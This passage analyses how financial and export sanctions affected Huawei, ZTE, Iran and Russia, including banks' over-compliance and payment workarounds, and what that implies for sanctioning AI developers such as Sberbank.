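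In December 2019 Reuters reported that the first Trump administration's National Security Council had discussed adding Huawei to the SDN List and shelved the idea, but kept it as an option. Officials didn't explain the decision publicly, so any account of the reasons is partly inference.

The Treasury probably held back from full sanctions on Huawei mainly because of the damage they would do to other countries. Huawei did business in more than 170 countries, and phone companies in many of them could have lost the ability to pay for spare parts and repairs in dollars. The Treasury had already run into a similar problem with Rusal, a Russian aluminium producer. When it sanctioned Rusal in April 2018, the price of aluminium jumped, and the Treasury spent months softening the sanctions before lifting them.

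President Trump also wanted a trade agreement with China, and said in May 2019 that Huawei might be part of one. The Entity List was easier to adjust for such a deal because the Commerce Department could license some sales and refuse others. OFAC can issue licences too, but they are less useful because banks over-comply.

### Lost banks or lost chips?

Huawei's annual reports give its revenue in yuan. Ganglani (2026), in *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial*, has the figure for 2025.

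| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Change | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721.2 | +19.5% | First full year after HSBC's decision; Meng's arrest in December |
| 2019 | 858.8 | +19.1% | Entity List in May |
| 2020 | 891.4 | +3.8% | Loss of foreign chip factories in September |
| 2021 | 636.8 | −28.6% | First full year without those factories |
| 2022 | 642.3 | +0.9% | |
| 2023 | 704.2 | +9.6% | New phone with an advanced chip made in China |
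| 2024 | 862.1 | +22.4% | |
| 2025 | 880.9 | +2.2% | |

Huawei's revenue grew by almost a fifth in each of the two years after HSBC decided to end its relationship with the company. It also grew in Huawei's first year on the Entity List, helped by stockpiled parts and by chips that Huawei designed and had made in Taiwan. Revenue fell sharply after Washington extended its controls in 2020 to chips made abroad with American technology. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's best chips, stopped supplying it that September.

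The fall was also concentrated in the products that needed those chips. Revenue from phones and other consumer products halved in 2021, from 483 billion yuan to 243 billion, which accounts for about 94% of the company's total decline. Revenue from telecoms networks fell by only 7%, although Britain and other countries were banning Huawei's equipment at the time. If trouble with payments had been the main problem, network revenue should have fallen more, because the network business's customers all over the world paid through banks.

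Part of the fall in phone revenue came from the sale of Honor, Huawei's cheaper phone brand, in November 2020. Huawei sold Honor because it could no longer get chips for the brand's phones. Under new owners Honor could buy American chips again, and by early 2022 it had about a fifth of the Chinese phone market. The sale is the closest thing in the case to an experiment on chip access, but its effect can't be isolated because Honor also escaped Huawei's legal troubles and poor reputation with banks.

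Losing chips hurt Huawei far more than losing banks did, but Huawei lost only some of its banks and kept its access to dollars, so the comparison is little guide to what a full loss of banking would do. It didn't lose all its chips either, since some American companies had licences to sell it less advanced ones until 2024. Revenue also doesn't capture problems such as more expensive loans or slower payments. The figures show only that a large company with plenty of cash can lose a major international bank and keep growing, not whether Huawei would have survived being put on the SDN List.

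### ZTE stopped within weeks

ZTE, a smaller Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, was much more vulnerable to losing its supply of parts. In 2017 it agreed to pay $892 million to settle claims that it had shipped American technology to Iran and lied to investigators, according to the Global Legal Post's *Chinese telecom giant ZTE pleads guilty to Iran sanction violations*. In April 2018, after finding that ZTE had paid full bonuses to employees it had promised to punish, the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years.

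The ban on ZTE was harsher than the Entity List because the company had little hope of getting a licence. ZTE depended on American chips for many of its phones and much of its network equipment. On 9 May, less than four weeks after the ban, it announced that its main operations had stopped.

The ban didn't freeze ZTE's money, and in June the company still had enough dollars to agree to pay another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow. It also replaced its board and senior managers and accepted compliance monitors chosen by the US government. The Commerce Department lifted the ban in July, after Trump intervened at the request of China's president, Xi Jinping.

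ZTE is a better example than Huawei of a company that obeyed under pressure. It had few substitutes for American parts, and Washington offered it clear terms for relief. Huawei had its own chip designers, larger stocks of parts and far more cash, and Washington never made it a comparable public offer. Huawei also had a strong reason to stockpile, because it had seen ZTE stop work a year before Huawei itself was added to the Entity List.

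### Huawei as a maker of AI chips

Huawei's Ascend chips are now China's main alternative to those of Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for AI chips. Huawei announced the first Ascend chips in October 2018, seven months before the US added it to the Entity List, so US pressure did not create them. But the pressure forced Huawei to rely much more on Chinese factories, because TSMC stopped supplying it. Later US controls on Nvidia's best chips gave Huawei customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

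Ganglani reports that developers increasingly design Chinese models to run on Huawei's chips, even though Nvidia's are better for training. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairs, said in September 2026 that the company could not meet demand for its chips even within China and so had no plans for a full expansion abroad. Dexter Tiff Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told Ganglani that sanctions had made Beijing support Huawei more strongly and that the verdict would do the same. This is plausible, though Beijing was already spending heavily on domestic chips before 2019, and nobody knows how much it would have spent on Huawei without the sanctions.

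The pressure still cost Huawei a lot of revenue. Its 2025 revenue was 1% below its 2020 peak, before adjusting for inflation. If revenue had stayed at the 2020 level, the company would have taken in about 730 billion yuan (roughly $100 billion) more over those five years. Restrictions can therefore slow a company for years even if it eventually finds substitutes, but Washington has less to withhold as the company finds them.

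Huawei built its own supply of chips but can't do the same with dollars. Its AI business needs few dollars, though, because its AI chip customers are mostly Chinese and can pay in yuan. An SDN listing today would probably do more damage to Huawei's foreign network contracts than to its AI business.

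## What did cutting off Iranian banks achieve?

Huawei lost some of its banks but could still pay in dollars, whereas Iran lost almost all access to dollars. Iran regained some of its foreign banking in 2016 and lost it again in 2018. The US government's main aim was to limit Iran's enrichment of uranium, which makes fuel for power stations and, if taken further, material for bombs. Iran denied that it wanted a bomb.

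### Four steps between 2008 and 2012

American banks could not serve Iranian customers, but for years OFAC let them process "U-turn" payments involving an Iranian party, in which dollars came into New York from one foreign bank and went straight out to another. A Japanese refinery could pay for Iranian crude this way as long as neither bank dealing with New York was Iranian. OFAC withdrew this permission in November 2008. Iran moved more of its trade into euros, yen and UAE dirhams, and sold about as much oil as before.

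In July 2010, Congress targeted payments in those other currencies through the Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act. Under the Act, a foreign bank could lose its US correspondent accounts if it knowingly handled significant business for blacklisted Iranian banks or for the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces with large commercial interests. These were secondary sanctions, so they applied even when the payments were in euros.

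India's difficulties are probably the best evidence of what financial pressure did by itself, because India had no embargo on Iranian oil and wanted to keep buying it. In December 2010 its central bank stopped refiners from paying through a regional clearing system. They then paid through a small Iranian-owned bank in Hamburg until EU sanctions closed that route in May 2011. By the summer they owed Iran around $5 billion, and they then began to pay through Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank. Iran kept delivering oil on credit almost throughout, so the financial pressure delayed payment for months but did not stop the shipments.

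The third step, in December 2011, was a law aimed at Iran's central bank, which received most of the country's oil money. Foreign banks that settled oil purchases with it could lose their US accounts, unless their country had significantly reduced its purchases of Iranian oil in the previous 180 days. Congress chose gradual cuts because a sudden halt might have driven up the price of oil. Iran's main customers, including China, cut enough to qualify for the exemption.

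SWIFT disconnected about 30 Iranian banks in March 2012 to comply with an EU regulation. US senators had also been preparing sanctions against SWIFT and its directors. By then, few foreign banks wanted to take payment instructions from the Iranian banks, through SWIFT or any other channel.

The figures below are rounded. Those for crude exports come from OPEC, those for output from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and those for exchange rates from reports on Tehran's open market. Estimates of Iran's output vary by several percentage points.

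| Year | Crude exports (million barrels a day) | Rials per dollar, end of year | Change in output, year to next March | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2.4 | 10,000 | +1% | End of U-turn payments in November |
| 2011 | 2.5 | 15,000 | +3% | First full year of the 2010 law |
| 2013 | 1.2 | 30,000 | −2% | SWIFT, central bank and oil measures all in force |
| 2017 | 2.1 | 42,000 | +4% | Nuclear agreement in force |
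| 2019 | 0.7 | 130,000 | −7% | US sanctions back in force |

The table has no row for the worst year of the first round of sanctions. Iran's output fell by around 7% in the year to March 2013, and in October 2012 a dollar briefly cost more than 35,000 rials.

### How much of this was finance?

In July 2012 the European Union also stopped buying Iranian oil and banned its insurers from covering tankers that carried it. The EU had bought around 600,000 barrels a day in 2011, so its embargo accounts directly for a little under half of the 1.3 million barrels a day that Iran lost by 2013. Asian buyers that had no embargo of their own accounted for most of the rest. They were responding to both the threat against their banks and the loss of European insurance, and it is hard to estimate how much each contributed.

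Financial sanctions also reduced the value of the oil that Iran still sold, which an embargo alone would not have done. From February 2013, US law required Iran's customers to hold payments in accounts in their own countries to keep their exceptions. Iran could spend the money on local goods, or on food and medicine, but could not bring it home. The US Treasury estimated in 2015 that Iran had over $100 billion in foreign reserves that it couldn't freely use, though debts and other commitments would have absorbed around half of that.

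The inflation is harder to attribute to either measure. Iran had cut fuel subsidies in late 2010, and its central bank was creating money to pay for a huge housing programme. Sanctions made both problems worse by cutting the supply of foreign currency, but prices would have risen quickly even without them.

### Bank of Kunlun

In July 2012 the Treasury used the 2010 law for the first time, against one bank in Iraq and one in China. Both lost access to US correspondent accounts. The Iraqi bank, Elaf Islamic Bank, reduced its Iranian business and regained access within a year, but the Chinese bank, Bank of Kunlun, did neither.

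Kunlun was a small bank from Xinjiang's oil region, controlled by the state-owned China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC). The Treasury accused it of providing services worth hundreds of millions of dollars to at least six blacklisted Iranian banks. After Kunlun lost its US accounts, Washington had little left to threaten it with, short of a full asset freeze. Chinese oil buyers paid into Iranian accounts at Kunlun, and Iran used the balances to pay Chinese exporters. Because Kunlun would take Iranian customers, China's large banks could turn them away and protect their dollar business.

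The sanction therefore helped to create a bank that specialised in sanctioned trade. The arrangement had drawbacks for Iran, which could spend the money mostly on Chinese goods and had little power to bargain over their price. When American oil sanctions returned in late 2018, even Kunlun told customers that it would handle only humanitarian and other permitted trade, probably because CNPC still had a large international business to lose. According to Israel National News, an Iranian company called RUNC has since built a messaging system meant to let the country's banks work with foreign partners, including Kunlun.

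### What the 2015 agreement bought

Under the agreement of July 2015, Iran cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from around ten tonnes to 300 kilograms and its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000. It also accepted much closer inspections. In return, the other parties lifted the oil embargo, reconnected most Iranian banks to SWIFT and let Iran use its money abroad.

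Financial pressure probably helped produce this bargain. Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidential election in June 2013 after promising to get sanctions eased, and the first interim deal followed within six months. Under that deal, Iran received $4.2 billion of its own frozen money in instalments as it met its commitments. Iranian negotiators spent much of the next two years arguing over which banks and funds would be released, and when.

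American and Iranian officials met secretly in Oman in 2012, and the talks moved forward after Washington signalled that it could accept some enrichment on Iranian soil, as Iran had demanded for years. Iran had also strengthened its bargaining position under sanctions, going from roughly 5,000 centrifuges at the end of 2008 to 19,000 five years later, and the fear of an Israeli attack gave all sides another reason to settle. Sanctions probably affected the timing and gave Washington something valuable to trade. They did not make Iran give up enrichment, and I doubt that any amount of banking pressure would have produced a deal without a concession on that point.

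The relief was hard to deliver. The agreement left most US primary sanctions in place, so Iran still couldn't use the dollar, and large European banks avoided even business in euros. In May 2016 the US Secretary of State, John Kerry, met bankers in London to assure them that they could lawfully deal with Iran. Stuart Levey, who had earlier run the Treasury's campaign to persuade banks to leave Iran, was by then HSBC's chief legal officer. He replied in a newspaper article that HSBC had no intention of dealing with Iran.

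Iran's oil sector recovered even though the big banks refused to return. The IMF estimated that Iran's total output grew by more than 12% in the year to March 2017, but by only about 3% outside the oil sector. Iran could therefore regain most of its lost output by selling crude again, which suggests that lost oil sales had done more damage to output than lost banking, at least in the short run.

### The withdrawal and Europe's way around it

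President Trump left the agreement in May 2018, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept to its nuclear limits. The United States had restored all the suspended sanctions by November. Britain, France and Germany stayed in the agreement, and the EU extended its Blocking Statute to the American measures. Most large companies left Iran anyway. SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks that November without any European order.

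Iran's crude exports fell to about 0.7 million barrels a day in 2019, well below their 2013 level, even though Europe did not impose an embargo this time. The threat of American sanctions alone had a larger effect than the combined measures of 2012. Because the threat covered oil buyers, shipowners and insurers as well as banks, the fall in exports doesn't isolate the effect of dollar clearing, but it shows that Washington no longer needed its allies' consent.

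In January 2019, the three European governments set up INSTEX, a company in Paris, to let trade with Iran continue without payments crossing Iran's border. Suppose a German company sells medicine to Iran and an Italian company buys Iranian pistachios. Through INSTEX, the Italian buyer would pay the German seller in euros, and a partner company in Tehran would have the Iranian medicine importer pay the pistachio grower in rials.

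INSTEX completed one transaction, an export of medical goods worth about €500,000 in March 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023. The method needs roughly equal trade in both directions, but Europe bought almost nothing from Iran after its refiners stopped buying Iranian oil. Companies also feared American penalties even for trading humanitarian goods. Each side made a complaint that seems fair. The European governments blamed Iran for obstructing further deals, and Iran said INSTEX was useless without oil.

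### Halkbank

Halkbank held money that Iran had earned by selling oil and gas to Turkey. American prosecutors alleged that Reza Zarrab, a gold trader, worked with the bank's managers to get the money out, first by buying gold for export and later by faking food purchases. The prosecutors put the total at about $20 billion, of which around $1 billion passed through the US financial system. Zarrab pleaded guilty and testified against Mehmet Hakan Atilla, a deputy general manager, whom a New York jury convicted in January 2018.

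Prosecutors charged Halkbank itself in October 2019. The bank argued for years that its state ownership made it immune from prosecution, and Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, repeatedly asked American presidents to end the case. In March 2026 the Justice Department accepted a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends the charges as long as the bank meets certain conditions. A commentary on Conservative Article Annals (2026) describes the agreement as part of a pattern of leniency toward Turkey and calls Halkbank one of the largest violators of the Iran sanctions.

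BNP Paribas, a private bank with a New York branch to protect, pleaded guilty and paid a huge penalty, while Halkbank had the support of a NATO ally's government. A foreign bank's exposure to American penalties therefore depends partly on who will lobby for it in Washington.

### Operation Economic Outcast

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and Iran largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil. On 24 August, with the war unresolved, the US Treasury began Operation Economic Outcast, a campaign to cut Iran's remaining financial links. The Treasury extended the threat of secondary sanctions to five more sectors of Iran's economy, including technology and digital assets, and said it would give each country a deadline to close the Iranian business that American officials had identified, according to its *Treasury Launches Unprecedented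 Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day*.

Much of that business runs through exchange houses. An Iranian importer who needs to pay a supplier in China gives rials to an exchange house in Tehran. The exchange house tells a front company in Hong Kong or Dubai, which holds the proceeds of Iranian exports, to pay the supplier. The foreign bank sees one trading company paying another. Like INSTEX, the system matches payments on both sides of the border, but it draws on export earnings and hides the Iranian party. Affiliates of Iranian banks, known as rahbar companies, manage many of these front companies.

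The Treasury has used different tools against the foreign banks in these networks:

| Date in 2026 | Bank | Accusation | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 August | UAE branches of Banque Misr, an Egyptian bank | About $1.8 billion handled for 103 suspected front companies since January 2024 | Proposed loss of US correspondent accounts |
| 4 September | Golden Global Bank, Türkiye | Helping to turn oil revenue from China into cash and gold | Blocking sanctions |
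| 14 September | VTB, Russia | Links with Iranian banks and a system for settling in rials and roubles | Added Iran-related blocking sanctions |
| 2 December | UAE branches of United Bank Limited, a Pakistani bank | Over $775 million handled for suspected fronts since January 2024 | Proposed loss of US correspondent accounts |

The Banque Misr proposal rests on Section 311, the money-laundering power. American banks would also have to take reasonable steps to stop the bank's UAE branches from sending payments through another foreign bank's US account (U.S. Treasury, *Iran's Access to UAE Banks Targeted Under Operation Economic Outcast*). The proposal would not apply to Banque Misr's operations in Egypt or elsewhere. Two days later, Egyptian and Emirati regulators said the branches were conducting business as usual (The National, *Banque Misr branches in Emirates 'conducting business as usual'*,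 2026). The UAE central bank gave a similar assurance about United Bank's branches in December (The National, *UAE Central Bank says all branches of Pakistan's United Bank to continue*, 2026). These statements don't show that the threat failed, because a branch can stay open and do business in dirhams without access to dollars.

The United States treated Golden Global Bank most harshly, freezing its assets and warning that foreign banks could lose their US accounts for dealing with it. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Severs Iranian Regime's Financial Lifelines in Türkiye* accuses the bank of handling tens of millions of dollars for the Revolutionary Guards' foreign operations arm, a tiny sum compared with the amount alleged in the Halkbank case.

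The US Treasury's new sanctions on the Russian bank VTB over alleged deals with Iran could do little further damage to VTB, which had been under blocking sanctions since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They mainly threaten banks in third countries that still deal with VTB, as The Jerusalem Post's *US Treasury sanctions Russia's VTB bank, accuses it of Iran deals* explains.

In November the Treasury sanctioned more than two dozen exchange houses, front companies and managers. One Dubai company had sent and received over $170 million, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions Two Dozen Iranian Exchange Houses and Front Companies* (2026). The Treasury also sanctioned an Iranian exchange centre that matches importers with exporters for tens of billions of dollars of trade a year. Banque Misr's suspected Iranian business was about $700 million a year, so closing that route would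 affect only a few percent of a total that size. The network has thousands of front companies and can register new ones cheaply. Banks willing to take them as customers are harder to replace, which is a good reason to target banks.

In early September, Amiri and Wilks (2026), in *US issues sanctions on Turkish bank*, judged that the US effort to make Iran's trading partners cut ties with it had so far failed. Al-Monitor's *US sanctions Turkey based bank over Iran ties* (2026) noted that the Treasury had also spared Iran's financial links to China, its largest trading partner.

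Iran's economy has nevertheless deteriorated badly. The dollar passed two million rials in August and three million on 29 November, and consumer prices in October were 88.7% higher than a year earlier, according to The Levant Files' *Iran Under Economic and Social Duress* (2026). Iran's president admitted that the country had no money and said the economic war was harder than a war fought with missiles (Ma, *'We have no money.'*, 2026).

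Bank sanctions probably did not cause most of this. The US Navy was blockading Iran, and by November no Iranian oil was at sea beyond the blockade, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Targets Corrupt Regime Insiders Exploiting Iran's Oil Sector*. Without oil shipments, Iran had few export earnings for banks to block. War damage and years of earlier inflation may also have contributed, and nobody has published a convincing way to separate the causes.

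### What Iran kept doing

Iran enriched uranium under every round of sanctions. It began enriching to 20% in 2010, far above the level most power stations need, and stopped only under the interim deal of 2013. In 2015 it accepted its tightest nuclear limits in return for sanctions relief. It stayed within them for about a year after the United States withdrew from the deal and ended the relief, then broke them one by one. In April 2021 it reached 60%, a short technical step from the roughly 90% used in weapons. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, international inspectors estimated that it had about 440 kilograms of uranium at 60%.

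Iran also kept building missiles, arming allied groups abroad and buying foreign parts. In August 2026 the U.S. Treasury sanctioned a network of more than 20 companies and people in the Middle East and East Asia that had obtained laser optics, navigation instruments and laboratory equipment for Iranian military institutions. Several Hong Kong companies had each paid the network tens of thousands of dollars. Payments that small are easy to hide in ordinary trade, and a government short of foreign currency can still give them priority over food imports.

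## What did the sanctions on Russia show about a large economy under financial attack?

Russia was a much harder target than Iran. It had the eleventh-largest economy in the world in 2021, and Europe could not quickly replace its oil and gas. The United States and its allies still cut several of Russia's biggest banks off from the dollar within six weeks of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. At the end of 2023, Washington also began threatening foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military suppliers. That threat is the closest precedent for sanctions on an AI developer, because Washington was trying to stop a country from buying particular technology by frightening the banks that handled the payments.

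### The measures of 2022

The allies froze about $280 billion that Russia's central bank and state savings fund held abroad, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025). A central bank can support its currency by selling reserves such as dollars and buying its own money. *The Economics of Sanctions* (Itskhoki and Ribakova, 2024) puts Russia's total reserves at $604 billion in late March 2022, so Russia had lost the use of nearly half.

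OFAC put VTB, Russia's second-largest bank, on the SDN List on the day of the invasion. It gave American banks a month to close the correspondent accounts of Sberbank, the largest, and then blocked Sberbank completely in April. The EU made SWIFT disconnect seven Russian banks in March and Sberbank in June. But Gazprombank stayed on the network because European companies paid for gas through it, and an American licence let even blocked banks handle energy payments.

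The partial SWIFT ban still disrupted trade. Using records of individual transactions, Jiao linked the removal of Russian banks to falls in exports to Russia of 24% from the EU and 53% from the United States. Chinese exports fell by less than 5%. Bans on particular goods also had a large effect. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) compared goods that Western countries had banned with goods they had not, and found that Russian imports of the banned goods fell by 55%.

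For a few weeks Russia seemed close to financial collapse. The rouble lost more than a third of its value, and depositors queued at Sberbank's cash machines. The central bank raised its interest rate from 9.5% to 20% on 28 February, lent freely to banks and restricted moving money abroad. By April the markets had calmed enough for it to start cutting the rate. Itskhoki and Ribakova warn that sanctions did not cause all of the panic, since the war itself also surprised most Russians.

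### Why the early forecasts were wrong

In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected Russia's output to fall by 8.5% that year. The Institute of International Finance, a banking association, had forecast a fall of 15%. Russia's statistics agency first reported a fall of 2.1% and later revised it to 1.2%. For 2023 it reported growth of 3.6%.

Oil and gas explain much of the gap. The allies took almost a year to cut their purchases substantially, and prices were high in the meantime. Russia earned $238 billion more from abroad in 2022 than it paid out, more than twice its previous record. This surplus let it replace the foreign currency it had lost, although part of the surplus arose only because Russian companies could not buy the imports they wanted.

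A standard formula in trade theory, which Itskhoki and Ribakova use, also suggests that a large economy can lose a lot of trade without a collapse in output. The proportional change in real income is −(1/ε) times the change in the logarithm of λ, where λ is the share of a country's spending that goes on its own goods and ε measures how easily buyers switch between foreign and domestic goods. Russia's imports before the war were around 16% of its output, so λ was about 0.84. If sanctions had permanently halved the import share, raising λ to 0.92, and ε were 4, a fairly typical value, the loss would be about 2.3% of income. The formula leaves out the cost of a sudden adjustment, and it averages over all goods, so it is little guide to the losses of an industry that depends on one imported part.

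GAO estimated how Russia's economy would have grown without the invasion and the sanctions by combining data from six countries, including Poland, Mexico and Saudi Arabia, weighted to match Russia's economy from 2017 to 2021. Russia's actual growth in 2022 was about six percentage points lower than this estimate. GAO found no statistically significant difference in 2023 or 2024, which means that growth returned to roughly its expected rate, not that Russia made up the lost output.

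The method can't separate the effects of the sanctions from those of the war. War spending also makes the economy look healthier in the later figures than it was, because a tank counts as output even if it is destroyed a month later. Military spending rose from 3.6% of Russia's output in 2021 to an estimated 7.1% in 2024.

### Executive Order 14114

By late 2023 Russia could again buy much of the foreign technology it needed for weapons. The allies had drawn up a list of 50 "high priority" product categories, including chips, radio parts, bearings and machine tools. FREE Policy Briefs' *Using the Financial System to Enforce Export Controls* summarises a study by the think tank Bruegel, which found that Russia imported $12.5 billion of these goods in 2023, only 2% less than before the war. Figures from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) show a much weaker recovery. Imports fell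 from $12.2 billion in 2021 to $7.3 billion in 2022, then rose to $8.2 billion in 2023. But GAO adjusted for inflation and relied on what other countries reported selling to Russia, which misses goods that passed through places that keep poor trade records.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14114 on 22 December 2023. It let the Treasury close a foreign bank's US correspondent accounts, or freeze its assets, if the bank handled a significant transaction for anyone under US sanctions for working in Russian technology, defence, construction, aerospace or manufacturing (Federal Register, *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to the Russian Federation's Harmful Activities*, 2023). A bank faced the same penalties for a significant transaction involving Russia's "military-industrial base", even if nobody in the deal was on the SDN List (LexBlog, *Executive Order Imposes New Russia Sanctions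 for Foreign Financial Institutions*, 2024). The Treasury did not have to show that the bank knew what it was paying for.

A factory in the Urals might buy a Chinese machine tool and send yuan to the seller's bank in Zhejiang. The payment has no link to the United States. The bank sees an invoice for industrial equipment but can't tell whether the factory makes tractors or shells. If it accepts the payment and the factory makes shells, it could lose its dollar account in New York. It can investigate every such customer, which is expensive, or refuse all Russian payments.

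In June 2024 the Treasury extended its definition of Russia's military-industrial base to include everyone blocked under its main Russia sanctions programme. This covered most of Russia's banks (Koning, 2024, *The intensifying effort to isolate Russia's banks*). A Chinese bank could now risk US sanctions for dealing with Sberbank, even if the payment was for civilian goods such as shoes.

Some specialists doubted that banks would take the threat seriously. One said in Global Trade Review's *US fires secondary sanctions warning to trade banks* that the test would be whether OFAC penalised a foreign bank. Large Chinese banks reacted before that happened. When OFAC blocked a Kyrgyz bank, Keremet, in January 2025 for helping a Russian defence bank evade sanctions, the threat had already been disrupting payments for a year.

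### Returned payments and higher fees

Most of what is known about payments in 2024 comes from traders and bankers who spoke to journalists, often anonymously. In April, four sources told Reuters that middlemen were handling up to half of Russia's payments to China (AML Intelligence, *Half of Russia’s payments to China made through middlemen, sources say*, 2024). A Chinese trader of consumer goods told the South China Morning Post that banks checked every deal by hand and that payments took three weeks to arrive (*China’s exporters, eager for Russia foothold, tread lightly*).

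In July the Russian business daily Kommersant reported that Chinese banks were returning about 80% of yuan transfers from Russian buyers, and that some suppliers waited six months for their money (Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Some 80% of Russian payments to China returned amid increasing Western pressure* (2024)). China's exports to Russia that summer were no lower than a year earlier, so if the 80% figure is roughly right, most buyers whose payments came back must have found another way to pay.

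By August, payments worth tens of billions of yuan were stuck, and middlemen's fees had risen from almost nothing to 6%, according to Reuters' *Russia payment hurdles with China partners intensified in August, sources say*. Russia Matters' *The Rise of Russia’s Foreign Trade Middlemen* gives fees of up to about 8% and delays of five days to three weeks.

Smaller companies had the most trouble. Payments between large state companies still went through, and bankers said oil and grain exporters were paid without difficulty (The Moscow Times, 2024). The restrictions also affected importers of clothes and cars, which in most cases had nothing to do with weapons, so this was over-compliance on a national scale. An AI developer with strong state backing might fare more like the state companies than the clothing importers.

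### What happened to controlled electronics

Trade statistics are more reliable than traders' accounts, though they cover only what countries report. *Behind the Scenes* (Sher, 2024) uses Chinese customs data on the high-priority goods. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) combines Chinese data with other countries' reports to the United Nations. Both compare exports before and after the American threats, without a control group.

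| Exports to Russia, per month | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese high-priority goods | Over $600 million (December 2023) | Just over $300 million (spring 2024) | Sher |
| Indian electronic parts, navigation equipment and cameras | $137 million (August 2024) | $7 million (September 2024) | Risinger and colleagues |
| Malaysian bearings, optics and similar parts | $20 million (August 2024) | Under $1 million (most of 2025) | Risinger and colleagues |

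The Chinese figure probably overstates the order's effect, because December 2023 was a peak and exports might have fallen anyway. Chinese companies also returned to this trade after a lull in the summer of 2024. Still, the fall was large and came as banks were becoming more cautious.

The Indian case is more striking. India sold Russia $1 million to $10 million of these goods in a typical month of 2023, and sales then grew quickly. In July 2024 the US deputy Treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, reportedly warned India's banking association that its members could face sanctions. Sales peaked the next month and then almost stopped. Risinger and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the order. The delay is plausible, since goods already under contract could still have shipped in August. But a few large purchases could also produce such a short peak, and some of the trade may have moved to countries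 that don't report their exports.

China's total exports to Russia also fell, by 13% in March 2024 and 10.8% in April compared with a year earlier, measured in yuan (Zawya's *China's exports to Russia fall again in April*). They had grown at double-digit rates during 2023, so the growth rate dropped by more than those percentages.

### How the trade adapted

Within months, Russian and Chinese companies found other ways to pay. *Russia's weak spot* (Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński) describes small Chinese banks near the Russian border that partly replaced the big state banks. Like Bank of Kunlun in the Iranian case, a small bank with few foreign customers has less to lose if it is cut off from dollar clearing in New York. Researchers at Renmin University in Beijing had proposed using smaller banks to get around the threat of secondary sanctions (Jennings, *China, Russia could bypass barriers to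 buoy business as Western sanctions bite*).

These banks lacked the staff and systems to handle all of the trade. By June 2024, the Treasury was already looking for ways to target them, according to The Moscow Times (2024), and the EU banned dealings with two of them in July 2025.

Many importers instead paid through agents with partner companies in China or a third country, much as Iranian importers use exchange houses. Others used netting, in which one Russian company's export earnings in China paid for another's imports. Europe's INSTEX scheme for Iran used the same method, but netting worked much better for Russia because its large sales of oil and other goods to China earned its exporters plenty of yuan. Some companies also turned to cash, gold, barter or cryptocurrency.

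China's exports to Russia had returned to the previous year's level by early summer and were 10% above it in August. They reached a record $11.25 billion in September, partly because car makers hurried to deliver before Russia raised a charge on imported cars.

### How long the squeeze lasted and what it cost

The fall in China's total exports lasted only a few months, but the payment problems lasted much longer. Ribakova (2025) told a US congressional commission that the threat of secondary sanctions was still holding back trade and payment links between China and Russia. In June 2026 Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank's first deputy chairman, complained that payment routes had become many times more complex and that intermediary banks often rejected payments without a detailed explanation (Ma 2026, *Do China-Russia trade payment frictions show limits of de-dollarisation?*).

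Chinese exports to Russia fell again in 2025, by 11.9% in the first ten months (Kulakova, in *China–Russia Trade Falls Nearly 9% in 2025 Amid Sanctions Pressure*). OSW, a Polish research centre, attributes the decline largely to cars, which Moscow was trying to keep out, so most of it should not be credited to the banks. The United States had also paused new sanctions on Russia, according to *Dropping the Baton* (2025), a report for Democratic senators by the minority staff of the Senate Banking and Foreign Relations Committees.

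Russia spent roughly $115 billion on Chinese goods in 2024. If middlemen handled half of that and charged 6%, their fees would have come to about $3.5 billion, or less than 0.2% of Russia's output. By comparison, Itskhoki and Ribakova cite an estimate that the war and sanctions cost Russia $128 billion in export earnings, mostly because it sold less oil and gas or sold it at lower prices.

Besides paying fees, importers couldn't use money that was in transit for weeks, and some small importers gave up. Russia's total imports in the first eight months of 2024 were $187 billion, about 8% less than a year earlier. Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński argue that more expensive imports also pushed up inflation, which was above 9% that August, but heavy war spending and a shortage of workers would have caused high inflation anyway.

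The US Commerce Department estimated that Russia paid about 135% more for microelectronics after invading Ukraine. The department attributes the increase to export controls, and its estimate does not show how much the threat of sanctions on banks added to prices.

For an AI developer, a 6% fee on imported chips would be a nuisance, and a delay of several months could be more serious. Chinese banks may also be less willing to abandon a Chinese developer than they were to drop Russian customers. Russia was a small market for the big Chinese banks, so they could drop those customers with little loss. Refusing one of China's leading technology companies would be far harder to explain to the Chinese government.

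### Sberbank under full blocking sanctions

Sberbank, one of Russia's main AI developers, has been on the US SDN sanctions list since 6 April 2022 and has kept releasing models. In July 2026 it introduced GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, which it offers free to users and as an open model for developers, according to Ведомости's *«Сбер» представил новую флагманскую ИИ-модель GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* (2026). On 26 November it announced GigaChat 4, a smaller version, GigaChat 4 37B, and Kandinsky 6.5, a family of models that make images and video (Ведомости's *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (2026)). Sberbank says GigaChat 4 can work for hours without help (Сергеева (2026), in *Сбер представил флагманскую модель GigaChat 4*).

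Sberbank's earlier GigaChat models were available for download from Hugging Face in 2024 and 2025, more than two years after OFAC blocked the bank. In this case, at least, blocking the developer did not keep its open-weight models off an American website. This doesn't show whether hosting them was lawful.

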